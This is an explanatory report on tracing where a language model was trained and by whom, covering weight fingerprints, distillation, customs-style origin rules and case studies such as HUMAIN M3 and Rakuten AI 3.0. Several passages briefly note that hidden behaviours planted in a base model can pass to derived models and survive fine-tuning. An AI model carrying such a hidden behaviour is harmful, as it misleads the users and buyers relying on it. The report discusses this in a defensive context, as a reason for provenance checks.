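# Inferring where a hidden AI model was trained, by whom and how

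## What a model's origin consists of and what traces training leaves

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training the model on large amounts of text. Attribution is a stated judgement about where such a model came from. Analysts attempt it when a company sells a model under a doubtful label, when somebody leaks a model, or when a developer puts one online under a code name without identifying itself (a stealth release). *AIBoMGen* (2026), a proposal for automatically recording how developers make their models, points out that users can rarely tell from a model itself where, how and on what data it was trained. Analysts therefore work from the side effects of training, which differ from stage to stage.

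### How a language model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, divides model development into stages and notes that different developers sometimes carry out different stages. This split causes much of the confusion about a model's origin.

A developer first chooses an architecture, which sets how many layers of processing the model has, how wide each layer is and how the layers connect. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the parts of the input that matter most for the next step. Anyone who downloads the model can read the details of its architecture in a small configuration file. These details are weak evidence that one model was derived from another, because an architecture is easy to copy. Cisco, which publishes a tool for tracing models, observes that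 Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all build from the same parts, and that a configuration file cannot show whether anyone copied the weights.

The next component is the tokenizer, which splits text into numbered pieces, called tokens, before the model processes it. An algorithm builds the tokenizer's vocabulary from a sample of text, so the vocabulary reflects what the developer put in the sample. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, reports that Arabic made up about 24% of the text used to build the tokenizer for its family of six models. That is a far larger share than a general-purpose multilingual tokenizer would get, and anyone with the tokenizer files could notice the emphasis. But developers also reuse entire tokenizers from other models. According to Cisco, StableLM and Pythia use the same tokenizer even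 though they share no weights.

The developer then fills the weights with random numbers. A model that starts this way, with nothing taken from another model, is said to be trained from scratch. This is probably the most useful step for attribution. Two developers with the same plan and the same text still start from different random numbers, and training does not bring the weights to the same values, so close agreement between the weights of two models is very hard to explain except by copying. The starting numbers may also leave a trace. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that each random draw gives a model slight preferences for certain tokens, which remain detectable throughout later training.

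In pretraining, which comes next, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in this stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Work on that scale also leaves traces in the physical world, such as purchase orders, electricity bills and staff who were there.

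In the model, pretraining leaves a flavour of the data. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes a classifier that learned to tell public web datasets apart and could then sort the writing of models trained on them. The data is not the whole of it, though. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to guess which of several models had written a passage:

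| Models compared | Correct guesses | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Six public model families, trained on different data | 85.0% | 16.7% |
| Three sizes of model, same data | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Three models differing only in random seed | 46.1% | 33.3% |

A random seed is the number that fixes a model's starting weights and the order of its training text. The drop from the first row to the last suggests that most of the differences the classifier detects come from the training data, and a small remainder from the individual training run. These conditions favor the analyst, because the classifier had up to a million samples from each model and the right answer was always among the candidates.

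After pretraining, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often model conversations. Reinforcement learning lets it attempt tasks and adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that score well. Both stages shape the model's manner and habits, which any user can observe. The K2 Team accidentally demonstrated this with a large batch of synthetic coding sessions that all kept the project files in a folder called /workspace. The trained model went on looking for /workspace when the files were somewhere else, and its pass rate fell by 40%. An outsider who saw that behaviour could have inferred where the files were kept in the training data.

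The training examples may come from a stronger model. This is called distillation, and the two models are known as the student and the teacher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. The student may pick up the teacher's phrasing and habits, which the student's users can see, while the teacher's owner can see the requests that arrived at its servers.

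Developers also change finished weights directly. Merging combines the weights of several models by arithmetic, most simply by averaging them. The K2 Team trained five specialist models from a common starting point and merged them in a few minutes. Developers can also compress a model through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits, or pruning, which deletes the less useful weights. Any such change, however small, changes the file's cryptographic hash, a short checksum that identifies a file exactly. The weights usually stay close to their original values, and someone who has both sets can compare them.

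Finally, the developer releases the model as downloadable files or as a service, usually with a model card describing it. The developer writes the card, and no one else has to check it. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) say a proper training record could contain the versions of the data and code, the settings and seeds, the type of chip, and the start and end times. They add that developers rarely bind such claims cryptographically to the files they describe, so a true record can end up attached to the wrong model.

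Few of these traces are fingerprints, meaning measurable properties that survive modification and are unlikely to appear in an independently trained model. A quirk that a few hours of fine-tuning can remove is not a fingerprint, and neither is a tokenizer that many developers use. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) separates fingerprints that training leaves by itself from marks that a developer plants on purpose, which help only if the developer added them before release.

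### Five claims about one model

A model's origin can mean its developer, its base model, its teacher, the compute used to train it (the chips and the data centre), or its training recipe (the data and methods). People often conflate claims about these five things. A derived model is one whose training started from the weights of an already trained model, which is called its base model.

Suppose a start-up in Lisbon releases a chat model called Marlin. Its engineers downloaded the weights of an open base model from a laboratory in Seoul and fine-tuned the model on 40,000 answers from a teacher, an American company's chatbot. They rented chips in a Malaysian data centre and followed a recipe that a Canadian university had published. Marlin's developer, base model, teacher, compute and recipe each come from a different country, so people could correctly call it Portuguese because of its developer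 or Korean because of its base model.

The base model's own history complicates Marlin's origin further. Most of the computing behind Marlin happened during pretraining, either in Seoul or wherever the Seoul laboratory rented its machines. The question "Which chips trained Marlin?" therefore has one answer for the fine-tuning and another for nearly all the rest of the training.

Real models have origins just as mixed, and a model trained from scratch can still draw on other developers' models. K2-Horizon has no base model, since its developers started from random weights. But three of the six K2-Horizon models take their depth, width and attention layout from models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, so an analyst who compared only configuration files might mistake them for derivatives. The developers trained on Nvidia H200 chips, and their data includes material written by models from Moonshot,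 DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a smaller case, a Tamil language model whose developers pretrained it from scratch and then fine-tuned it on generated conversations in which Google's Gemma had written most of the replies.

People most often confuse the base model with the teacher. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, define two models as related when they inherit weights from a common ancestor. By that definition, a student trained from fresh weights is unrelated to its teacher, even if it imitates the teacher perfectly, and a merged model descends partly from each of its sources. Their comparison gives the same score in either order, so it can establish shared ancestry but cannot show which model descends from the other. Two similar models may also be siblings, fine-tuned separately from a common ancestor. *Independence Tests for Language Models*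 (2025) discusses this possibility alongside direct descent. Determining the direction of descent requires other evidence, such as release dates or training logs.

### Who can see what

An analyst with the model's weights has white-box access and can read every number, run the model privately and inspect its intermediate calculations. An analyst with black-box access can only send queries and see the outputs. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts both text and output probabilities as black-box evidence, but in practice they are worth separating. A model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary before it emits one, and a service that returns some of these probabilities reveals much more than one that returns only text.

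Commercial services now share fewer token probabilities than they used to. Most show at most the probability of the token the model produced, according to Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*. They could still use that probability and response times to estimate a model's width to within 23% on average and, for models above three billion parameters (weights), its depth and total size to within about 53%. The method took more than 200 billion tokens of queries and recovers only the architecture, which anyone may copy.

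A model's origin is hardest to infer from its text alone. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that methods with only query access are less reliable than methods that read the weights, because answers vary between runs while the weights stay the same. Text can also mislead investigators about the training hardware. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) used tiny rounding differences to identify the type of chip behind a model's answers. But that is the chip the model is running on now, and the developer may have trained it on different chips in another country.

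For some claims, the best evidence is outside the model. The owner of a teacher model can search its server logs for bulk requests, though the logs may not identify the true customer. A joint advisory from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), on distillation by Chinese companies describes how resellers obscure user details and how a gray market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", makes requests harder to trace. Chips can be traced through shipments, invoices and rental contracts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes locating chips through self-reports backed by physical inspection, or by monitoring the factories that make them. An engineer who worked on the training run can also confirm or refute most of the five claims, though their word may not be reliable.

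| Claim | Evidence in the files and weights | Evidence in the answers | Evidence outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Indirect: names in files, tokenizer choices | Indirect: style, the name the model gives itself | Staff, company records, the account that uploaded it |
| Base model | Strong: inherited weights | Weaker: similar responses | Training logs, release dates |
| Teacher | Little, if the student began from fresh weights | Borrowed phrasing and habits | The teacher's server logs |
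| Chips and data centre | Almost none | Only the chip now running the model | Shipments, invoices, inspections |
| Data and methods | Architecture, vocabulary | Habits left by particular datasets | Published recipe, training logs, staff |

The model itself is likely to be the best source of evidence only for which base model it was built from. Having all its weights hardly helps an analyst work out which chips it was trained on.

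### Why anyone asks

The most ordinary reason to trace a model's origin is to enforce a licence. An open model's licence may ban commercial use or require users to credit its makers, and Xu and colleagues note that third parties sometimes make minimal changes to such a model and redistribute it in breach of those terms. The licensor then has to show which base model was used. This question is more pressing when weights are stolen. An employee with access may leak a private model, or an intruder may take it, and the owner then has to recognise it under another name and perhaps after some fine-tuning.

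Users worry about a model's ancestry because a hidden behaviour planted in a base model may pass to models derived from it, and to products built on those models, such as a bank's chatbot. Cisco adds that a company that does not know a model's lineage cannot tell, after an incident, which of its other models have the same fault. Some of the pressure also comes from regulators, as the EU's AI Act requires documentation of training data and methods for systems it classes as high-risk.

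A developer that suspects distillation has to identify the teacher model and also show that the distillation was improper. The three US agencies' advisory calls distillation a legitimate and useful technique, but accuses six Chinese companies of abusing it through unauthorised access and breaches of terms of use. Even perfect proof that one model learned from another would not show that either had occurred.

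For export controls on advanced chips, the relevant facts are which chips the developer used, where they were located and how the developer got them. Procurement bans are less clear about which origin matters. A government that forbids its offices to buy models from a certain country may mean the country of the developer, of the base model, or both. If the ban covered South Korea, a purchasing officer considering Marlin would need to know whether a Portuguese company's fine-tuning had made it a Portuguese product, which cannot be determined by measuring the weights.

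## Deciding what counts as origin

The purchasing officer looking at Marlin needs a rule for what counts as origin before any evidence can help. Trade lawyers have argued for more than a century about how much work makes an imported article domestic, and a regulator, a ministry and a security company have recently written rules specifically for AI models. These rules conflict, so an analyst who doesn't say which one they are using can call the same model Chinese, Saudi or, less easily, American.

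### The case of HUMAIN M3

In September 2026 HUMAIN, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up in 2025, released an Arabic language model called HUMAIN M3. The company introduced it as a "100% Saudi Model", according to Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), an article about national AI models with Chinese foundations. Commenters were doubtful because the Shanghai company MiniMax had released a model called MiniMax M3 three months earlier. HUMAIN M3 has about 428 billion weights, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token, the same figures that SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3* gives for MiniMax's model. Sultan Alfaifi, who had posted the "100% Saudi" claim, then acknowledged that HUMAIN M3 was built on MiniMax's model.

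The slogan may never have been the company's official line. Huxiu dates the launch to 2 September, and the press release that HUMAIN (2026) issued on 3 September includes the words "Developed by MiniMax" in its title. The text of the announcement, published by GDN Online, describes a model "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax" and further pretrained on more than one trillion tokens of Arabic. Huxiu instead reports that HUMAIN did the extra training on its own text. If the announcement is right, a Chinese company did the training at both stages, and the Saudi company commissioned the model and put its name on it. The announcement doesn't name a data centre, so outsiders cannot tell which country the Arabic training took place in.

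HUMAIN does have a model with a better claim to the slogan. Huxiu notes that in 2025 the company released ALLaM 34B, which more than 120 specialists trained from scratch inside Saudi Arabia. A year later it chose a Chinese base for its flagship. Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”* (2026) cites a count by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, of 184 government-backed "sovereign AI" projects in 67 countries. The number that, like HUMAIN's flagship, are trained on top of somebody else's open weights has more than doubled since the end of 2024.

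### Corks and flashlights

American customs law has a test for this sort of problem, which began with a dispute over beer corks. Anheuser-Busch imported corks from Spain, paid duty on them, and used them to seal bottles of beer for export. It then asked for the duty back under a law that allowed refunds on imported materials used to manufacture something in the United States. Its staff had sorted and branded the corks, blown out the dust and worms, washed and steamed them, and dipped them in a secret bath of glycerin and alcohol. The process took up to three days, and without it the corks would have spoiled the beer.

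In 1908 the U.S. Supreme Court refused the refund, even though the treatment was skilled and commercially necessary. It held that manufacture requires a transformation that produces a new article "having a distinctive name, character, or use", and that a treated cork "is still a cork".

Lawyers now call this the substantial transformation test. A product's country of origin changes when processing in another country makes it a new article with a different name, character or use. Congress wrote the test into the Trade Agreements Act of 1979, which governs what foreign goods the federal government may buy, so it already applies to procurement cases much like the one about Marlin.

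In *Energizer Battery, Inc. v. United States* (2016), the U.S. Court of International Trade applied it to a military flashlight that Energizer assembled in Vermont from about fifty parts, nearly all of them Chinese. Assembly, testing and boxing took about seven minutes. The company pointed out that 45% of the $23.55 cost was incurred in the United States, and that none of the parts could work as a flashlight on arrival.

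The judge ruled that the flashlight was Chinese. He found that its parts had not changed in name, character or use. A lens ring in a finished flashlight is still called a lens ring, though courts treat the name as the weakest of the three factors. The character had not changed because no part changed its shape or material. The use had not changed because each part had arrived with a single predetermined purpose, and even the wires came cut to length. He also watched a video of the work and found it simple, since people who were not fully trained took only about six minutes longer. He gave little weight to cost, which was a subsidiary consideration at best.

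Earlier cases that the judge discussed mark out the ground on either side:

| Processing | New origin? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting and sewing bolts of cloth into pillowcases | Yes | The cloth became a different article |
| Galvanising cold-rolled steel sheet | Yes | Buyers could rarely substitute one steel for the other |
| Heat-treating, plating and assembling hand tools | No | The metal's microstructure changed, but its composition and purpose did not |
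| Fixing handles to pans | No | The pans already had their purpose |

The test gives weight to work that changes the product itself. This makes it fairly resistant to accounting tricks, since a company cannot give a product a new origin by paying high wages for simple work. But there is no minimum number of parts or minutes of work, and courts decide each case on its own facts, so an importer can exploit the test by changing where steps are done. If importing finished parts counts against it, it can import less finished ones, such as wire still on the reel, and do the cutting at home. This is legal planning, whereas lying about where the work happened is evasion, which customs authorities have to prove separately.

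### Software and the place of the build

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler then converts it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer can run. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning FLY Server* (2025) concerns a program for moving office documents, whose developer, AvePoint, divided the work between the United States and China. The developer's breakdown of hours was as follows:

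| Step | Hours in the US | Hours in China |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 18% | 2% |
| Interface | 10% | 0% |
| Specifications and architecture | 10% | 0% |
| Writing source code | 5% | 20% |
| Build (combining and compiling the code) | 15% | 0% |
| Testing | 5% | 10% |
| Release | 5% | 0% |

The agency found that the last substantial transformation took place in the United States. It based this on the software build rather than on the American share of the hours, which was 68%. It held that compiling changed the product's name, character and use by turning source code into object code, computer code into finished software, and instructions into an executable program. It cited its own earlier rulings. In one from 2016, the developer wrote the source code in Malaysia and compiled it in the United States, and in one from 2013, the code came from China. Both products counted as American for procurement.

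A program can therefore become American at the last step, which may be easy, even if nearly all the thought behind it was foreign. International Trade Today's *CBP US Is Country of Origin for Unifyia Platform Software* (2025) describes an authentication product whose source code a team in India developed and a team in the United States compiled. In the ruling, U.S. Customs and Border Protection describes the American team authorising the transfer of the code to a US-based platform, which then converts it automatically. That automatic conversion was part of what made the software American, although seven minutes of screwdriver work in Vermont did not make a Chinese flashlight American. The obvious way to exploit the rule is to write all the code abroad and rent an American server to compile it.

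Origin is harder to predict for products that combine hardware with software. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Origin of Tablet Computers Is Subject of CBP Ruling* reports on tablets from Taiwan whose American owner wrote and installed its own firmware, after which they could no longer run ordinary Android applications. CBP still considered them Taiwanese, because the tablets as imported already had what they needed to accept the firmware. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Rules on Origin of Ultrasound System* covers a medical scanner that CBP considered American, because it could produce a diagnostic image only after American workers had assembled and programmed it. The rulings seem to depend on whether the product could already do its job before the American work began.

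### Chips and the place of the wafer

Chips cross borders several times before anyone uses them. A company in one country designs the circuit, a factory in another prints it onto a disc of silicon called a wafer, and a third company may cut up the wafer and package the pieces. When China imposed retaliatory tariffs on American goods in April 2025, importers urgently needed to know which of these places counted as a chip's origin.

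On 11 April, the state-backed China Semiconductor Industry Association told its members that a chip's origin is the place where the factory made the wafer, whether or not the chip has since been packaged, according to *Regarding the "Origin" Identification Rules* (2025). The association was interpreting customs regulations that assign a new origin when processing moves a product into a different four-digit tariff category. Before this guidance, importers had often gone by the label on the product, according to TMTPost's *China Introduces New Rules on Chip Origin Certification* (2025).

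This rule ignores design. Baptista and Pan (2025), in *US chipmakers outsourcing manufacturing will escape China's tariffs*, concluded that American companies without factories in America would not pay the tariffs. TrendForce's *China’s New Chip Origin Rules Could Benefit Qualcomm, AMD* (2025) names Qualcomm and AMD as likely winners because TSMC makes their chips in Taiwan, and lists Intel, Texas Instruments and GlobalFoundries among the companies that could suffer because they manufacture in the United States. Chen, in the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the clarification should help China's own chip factories.

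Geopolitechs' *The Impact of the Tariff War on China’s Semiconductor Market* mentions speculation that sellers might avoid the wafer rule by rerouting chips through a third country or finishing assembly there. Neither would work, because neither changes where the wafer was made. Sellers could still move the wafer order to a factory in another country, but this is slow and expensive, and is presumably what a Chinese official would like American chip companies to do. The rule also has an odd result for models described as "trained on American chips". Nvidia's H200, which the K2 Team used, is an American design that TSMC makes in Taiwan, so the rule counts it as Taiwanese.

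### Rules written for models

In April 2026 Cisco published what it calls a Model Provenance Constitution, to define what its tracing tool is supposed to detect. It is the most detailed definition on offer. Two models are linked if at least one of five conditions holds:

- One began its training from the other's trained weights.
- One learned from the other by distillation.
- Someone produced one from the other mechanically, by quantising, pruning, merging or converting the format.
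- The two are identical copies.
- Any chain of these relationships connects them.

Eight kinds of resemblance do not count as shared origin. Five are independent reproductions of a published model, different sizes in one family, models of the same family trained separately on different text, separate runs from the same random seed, and similar designs that different teams reached on their own. The other three are matching dimensions, a shared tokenizer and a shared training objective. For example, Meta trained both Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B and released them under one name, but Cisco classes them as independent because neither model's weights came from the other.

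The exclusions in Cisco's definition help rule out loose claims about origin. Huxiu's article lists the Indian company Sarvam AI among those whose models have a Chinese base, although Sarvam described its model as trained from scratch. The evidence is that outsiders found an attention design and a reinforcement learning method associated with DeepSeek, and that Sarvam's chief executive admitted to admiring and learning from DeepSeek. Under Cisco's definition, those findings do not establish a link.

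Cisco's definition is weakest on distillation. It grounds provenance in the "derivation history of a model's trained weights", yet it counts a student as its teacher's descendant even if the student's weights started as random numbers. Thakur and Khoury's definition treats the two as unrelated. If distillation counts as descent, and descent can pass through a chain of models, it becomes hard to say where a family ends. K2-Horizon, for example, trained on text from four developers' models, and whether it is related to all of them depends on how much borrowed text amounts to distillation. Cisco lists synthetic data among the matters it expects to revise.

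Cisco also requires evidence of a link, which can be official documentation that names the parent, verification from the files and weights, or an outside analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. When the evidence is ambiguous, it labels the pair independent, reasoning that a false accusation does immediate harm, whereas other checks may catch a missed link. That default is sensible for a licensing dispute, but it gives a developer who keeps quiet and disguises the weights well enough the same label as one who started from scratch. A buyer worried about a planted behaviour might reasonably want the opposite default.

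Cisco sells security products, so it benefits if customers worry about lineage. Townsend (2026), in *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reported on later research in which Cisco warned that country-of-origin labels can hide what a model inherited. The warning is right about HUMAIN M3's slogan, and the default to "independent" gives Cisco fewer alarming findings to report. Its commercial interest is therefore a reason to check its results more than a reason to dismiss its definition.

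The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, so it matters when a company that modifies another's model becomes a provider itself. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use computing as an indicator. The modifier becomes a provider if its own training used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of a fixed threshold. That threshold is 10²³ arithmetic operations for most models and 10²⁵ for models the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

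The Commission's measure is at least a number, and it tracks how much work somebody did. It identifies a responsible company, but that company may be based anywhere. The measure favours modifiers who use little computing, because their duties stay light however much they change the model's behaviour. A company that wants to avoid the label can stop training just below the one-third threshold.

South Korea's rule is the strictest of these. Its science ministry required entrants to train from scratch in the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, a contest to select the teams that will build national models. Huxiu relays foreign press reports that at least three of the five finalists had used Chinese open models in some way. Image and audio components in Naver's entry resembled those of Alibaba's Qwen, and SK Telecom's code for running its model resembled DeepSeek's. Upstage had copied code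 from the Chinese developer Zhipu and left in some of the copyright notices.

In January 2026 the ministry ruled against Naver and eliminated it. The vision encoder in Naver's model, which turns images into numbers a language model can process, came with Qwen's trained weights. The ministry held that entrants could use open-source designs but had to reset the weights and do the training themselves. SK Telecom and Upstage went through, although Upstage had also been accused of copying weights for its Solar Open model.

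An encoder is a modest part of a large model, and a customs judge might well have treated it as one imported component in a new domestic product. But the Korean contest was meant to find out who could train every part of a model, so a single borrowed set of weights mattered a good deal. The rule rewards expensive work done at home, but it covers only the starting weights, not the training data. A team can reset every weight, train on millions of answers from a foreign chatbot, and still comply.

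### HUMAIN M3 under each rule

Customs officials wrote none of their rules for trained models, so the first three rows of this table apply them by analogy.

| Rule | Fact that decides it | Result for HUMAIN M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Name, character or use | Whether the Arabic training made a new article, and where it ran | Probably still the origin of MiniMax M3 |
| US software rule | Where the final build took place | Open; possibly American after one more step |
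| Chinese chip rule | Where the main manufacturing stage took place | Wherever MiniMax pretrained M3, probably China |
| Cisco's definition | Whether a chain of derivation exists | Derived from MiniMax M3; no nationality |
| EU threshold | Share of computing | MiniMax remains the provider on this measure, unless its figures are unavailable |
| Korean contest rule | Whose weights training started from | Not a domestic model |

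Under the rules above, no row can be classified as "Saudi" without further facts. That label would need a different rule, based on who commissioned the model, who owns the name or whose language it serves. Those criteria are reasonable, and people use them for films and football clubs.

The "American" result requires a contrived case. Suppose a cloud company in Virginia downloads the weights once HUMAIN publishes them, converts them to a more compact format and compiles them into a package with its own software. The software in the package would be American under the rulings on AvePoint and Unifyia, and a lawyer could argue that the weights had become part of it. The argument is poor because the nearest equivalent to compiling a model's source code is running its training program on its training data, which happened before the company converted the file. Still, the agency has accepted an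 automatic conversion as part of a transformation before, and an official who thought of a model as ordinary software might accept this one.

The European threshold gives a stranger result, and the arithmetic is short. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per active weight per token. For 23 billion active weights and one trillion tokens that comes to

6 × (23 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ operations.

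Both stages trained a model of the same size, so their compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens each used. If MiniMax trained M3 on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as the K2 Team used for its largest model, then the Arabic training added about 7% to the compute, well short of a third. It would reach a third only if MiniMax had used three trillion tokens or fewer, which would be very little for a leading model.

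On the same assumption about tokens, M3 took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, too few for the Act to presume systemic risk from computing alone. If the company doing the Arabic training could neither learn nor estimate MiniMax's figure, the substitute threshold would therefore be a third of 10²³, and the Arabic training used about four times that. Whether the company counts as a provider or only a modifier thus depends on what it knows about MiniMax's training run. In practice, HUMAIN could ask its contractor. The Act's definition of a provider also covers a company that has a model developed and markets it under its own name, so HUMAIN might owe the duties in Europe even if it never trained anything.

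### Whether fine-tuning makes a new article

The customs row in the table is marked "probably" because the analogy is imperfect. Further training can greatly change what people use a model for while barely changing most of its weights, and the customs test depends on both.

For HUMAIN M3 the change in use was moderate. Wallstreetcn reports that the new model averaged 89.37% on HUMAIN's seven Arabic tests, 9.03 points more than MiniMax M3, so the base model already scored about 80%. These are the developer's own figures on tests it chose, which would tend to flatter the improvement. The base model resembles the Taiwanese tablet, which could already do its job, or the hand tools whose metal was hardened but otherwise unchanged. HUMAIN M3 took far more work than seven minutes with a screwdriver, but the extensive work on Anheuser-Busch's corks was not enough to make them a new product.

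Turning a raw pretrained model into a usable assistant would be a stronger candidate. Few buyers would accept one in place of the other, which was the reason galvanised steel counted as a new article. Unlike a flashlight part, the raw model also has no fixed use on arrival, since its buyers might make it a tutor, a bank's chatbot or a programming assistant.

Whether fine-tuning gives a model a new origin depends on what counts as the model's "character". If its material is its weights, fine-tuning resembles heat treatment, which makes many slight internal changes but leaves the composition the same. If its character is its behaviour, slight changes may be enough. U.S. Customs and Border Protection still cites an old decision about blank memory chips, in which programming opened or closed tiny fuses and so gave each chip its function. The decision treated this minute physical change as establishing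 the essence of the article. It is the best precedent for arguing that fine-tuning confers a new origin.

The analogy is limited, though. Before someone programmed them, the memory chip stored nothing useful and the ultrasound scanner produced no images. For a language model, the equivalent of a blank chip is the file of random numbers with which pretraining begins. A pretrained model already contains nearly everything that fine-tuning will draw on. The customs cases therefore support treating pretraining as a substantial transformation, but fine-tuning only when the model could not do the job at all beforehand. Marlin's engineers would struggle to argue that their fine-tuning qualifies unless their base model was useless as an assistant when they got it.

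Origin may also depend on whether a change can be undone. In a footnote to the Energizer decision, the judge remarked that sewn pillowcases could never become bolts of cloth again, whereas someone could conceivably take the flashlight apart. Many developers fine-tune by training an adapter, a small, separate set of weights added to an unchanged base model, which anyone can remove to recover the original. A model with a detachable adapter is closer to the flashlight, while one trained further on a trillion tokens is closer to the pillowcases, even if both began from the same base.

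Whichever precedent is chosen, customs rules serve a different purpose from a security investigation. Customs officials must assign each product to one country, so they look for its last substantial transformation and disregard earlier steps. Japanese steel galvanised in New Zealand no longer counted as Japanese under one import arrangement, and disregarding where it started harmed nobody. But a behaviour hidden in a base model can survive fine-tuning, whatever country a customs officer would assign to the resulting model, so a security team also needs to know the model's earlier history.

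Other buyers care less about a model's history than about who can cut off their access. According to Wallstreetcn, a US export-control order in June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 model, which did not return worldwide until July. A government that had downloaded the weights of a Chinese model could have kept running it. Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* describes a hypothetical defence system with an American base model, a version fine-tuned on Australian secrets, Australian servers and regular updates from Anthropic. The underlying model would be subject mainly to US law. A minister could learn very little from the label "Australian" or "American" about whether the system would still work after a dispute with the US government.

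The purchasing officer would do better to drop the word "Korean" from the ban and write down what the government fears. If it fears planted behaviour, the ban should cover any model whose weights descend from a model trained by a company in the banned country, and that includes Marlin. If it fears sending money to that country's companies, the officer needs to see Marlin's licence and contracts, and a free download may be acceptable. If it fears losing access, the officer needs to know who holds the files and who can switch off the server.

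## Examining the files, the service and the model's own answers

If the officer bans every model whose weights descend from one trained in a particular country, somebody has to find out what Marlin's weights descend from. Analysts usually start with the easiest checks. A configuration file is a few kilobytes of text and takes a minute to read. Questioning a service takes an account and a little money. Comparing the weights of large models takes powerful hardware, since even a compressed copy can fill hundreds of gigabytes. The easier checks sometimes settle the question within hours, but in March 2026 they also led many developers to mistake a model from the phone maker Xiaomi for one of DeepSeek's.

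### Configuration files and the shape of the network

The Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March 2026. Rakuten (2026) introduced it as Japan's largest high-performance AI model and acknowledged that GENIAC, a government programme, had paid part of the training cost. The company said it had drawn on "the best from the open source community", without naming anybody. The model card doesn't name a base model either. It gives the model's size as 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token.

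Within hours, developers opened the configuration file and found the model's type given as "deepseek_v3", according to *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), by the Chinese outlet Zimubang. *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (King of Computer Media, 2026) reports that the file also contained the class name "DeepseekV3ForCausalLM", a width of 7,168 and 61 layers. All of these match DeepSeek V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek V3 also has 671 billion weights.

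Some of these entries are much easier to disguise than others. The loading software uses the type and class to choose which program to run, and a developer can rename both in a few minutes and supply a renamed copy of the program. The width and number of layers must match the weights or the model won't load, so changing them means altering the network itself.

Still, a developer could train a model of the same shape from scratch, because DeepSeek has published its design. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model: its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Zimubang reports that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, credits DeepSeek V3 for the mixture-of-experts design of its 975-billion-weight model, Inkling. Another American developer, Arcee AI, gave its model 256 experts, as many as DeepSeek V3 has. Arcee AI's *Trinity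 Large* reports that Trinity uses four experts for each token, compared with eight in DeepSeek V3, a difference that an analyst could look up.

A text search for familiar names can mislead too. In Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, the command for running a later version contains both "deepseek_r1" and "qwen3_coder". These are parsers, small programs that separate a model's reasoning and tool requests from the rest of its output. Arcee did its own pretraining, on 17 trillion tokens, and presumably chose output formats that existing free parsers could handle.

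Rakuten's match was much closer, covering every reported dimension. It is hard to believe that the model is unrelated to DeepSeek's, because Rakuten would have had to copy the whole design, pretrain 671 billion weights from random numbers, and then leave this out of a press release promoting the model.

The configuration file alone can't show which model in the V3 family Rakuten started from, because DeepSeek describes a later model, V3.1-Terminus, as having the same structure as V3. It also can't show how much training Rakuten added, since the file would look the same after a day of fine-tuning as after three months. King of Computer Media called the model a repackaged DeepSeek V3, but Rakuten reported fine-tuning it for Japanese.

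An analyst who compares only total parameter counts could miss a real match, because counts for the same model can differ. NVIDIA's *deepseek-v3.1-terminus* (2025) gives about 685 billion for a structure that other sources put at 671 billion, because some counts include an add-on module that predicts further tokens ahead. The download page for *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, a compressed copy of Rakuten's model offered by an account called rakuten-junliu, shows 380 billion because the compression packs two weights into most of the stored numbers. The dimensions of individual layers are safer to compare, and anyone can read them from the weight files without running the model.

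### Licences and leftover code

DeepSeek V3 came with the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. Rakuten first uploaded its model without the notice and under the Apache 2.0 licence. After developers complained, Rakuten added a file called NOTICE that acknowledged DeepSeek's copyright, according to Zimubang and King of Computer Media. This was the closest Rakuten came to an admission, and together with the configuration it leaves little doubt that the base model came from the DeepSeek V3 family.

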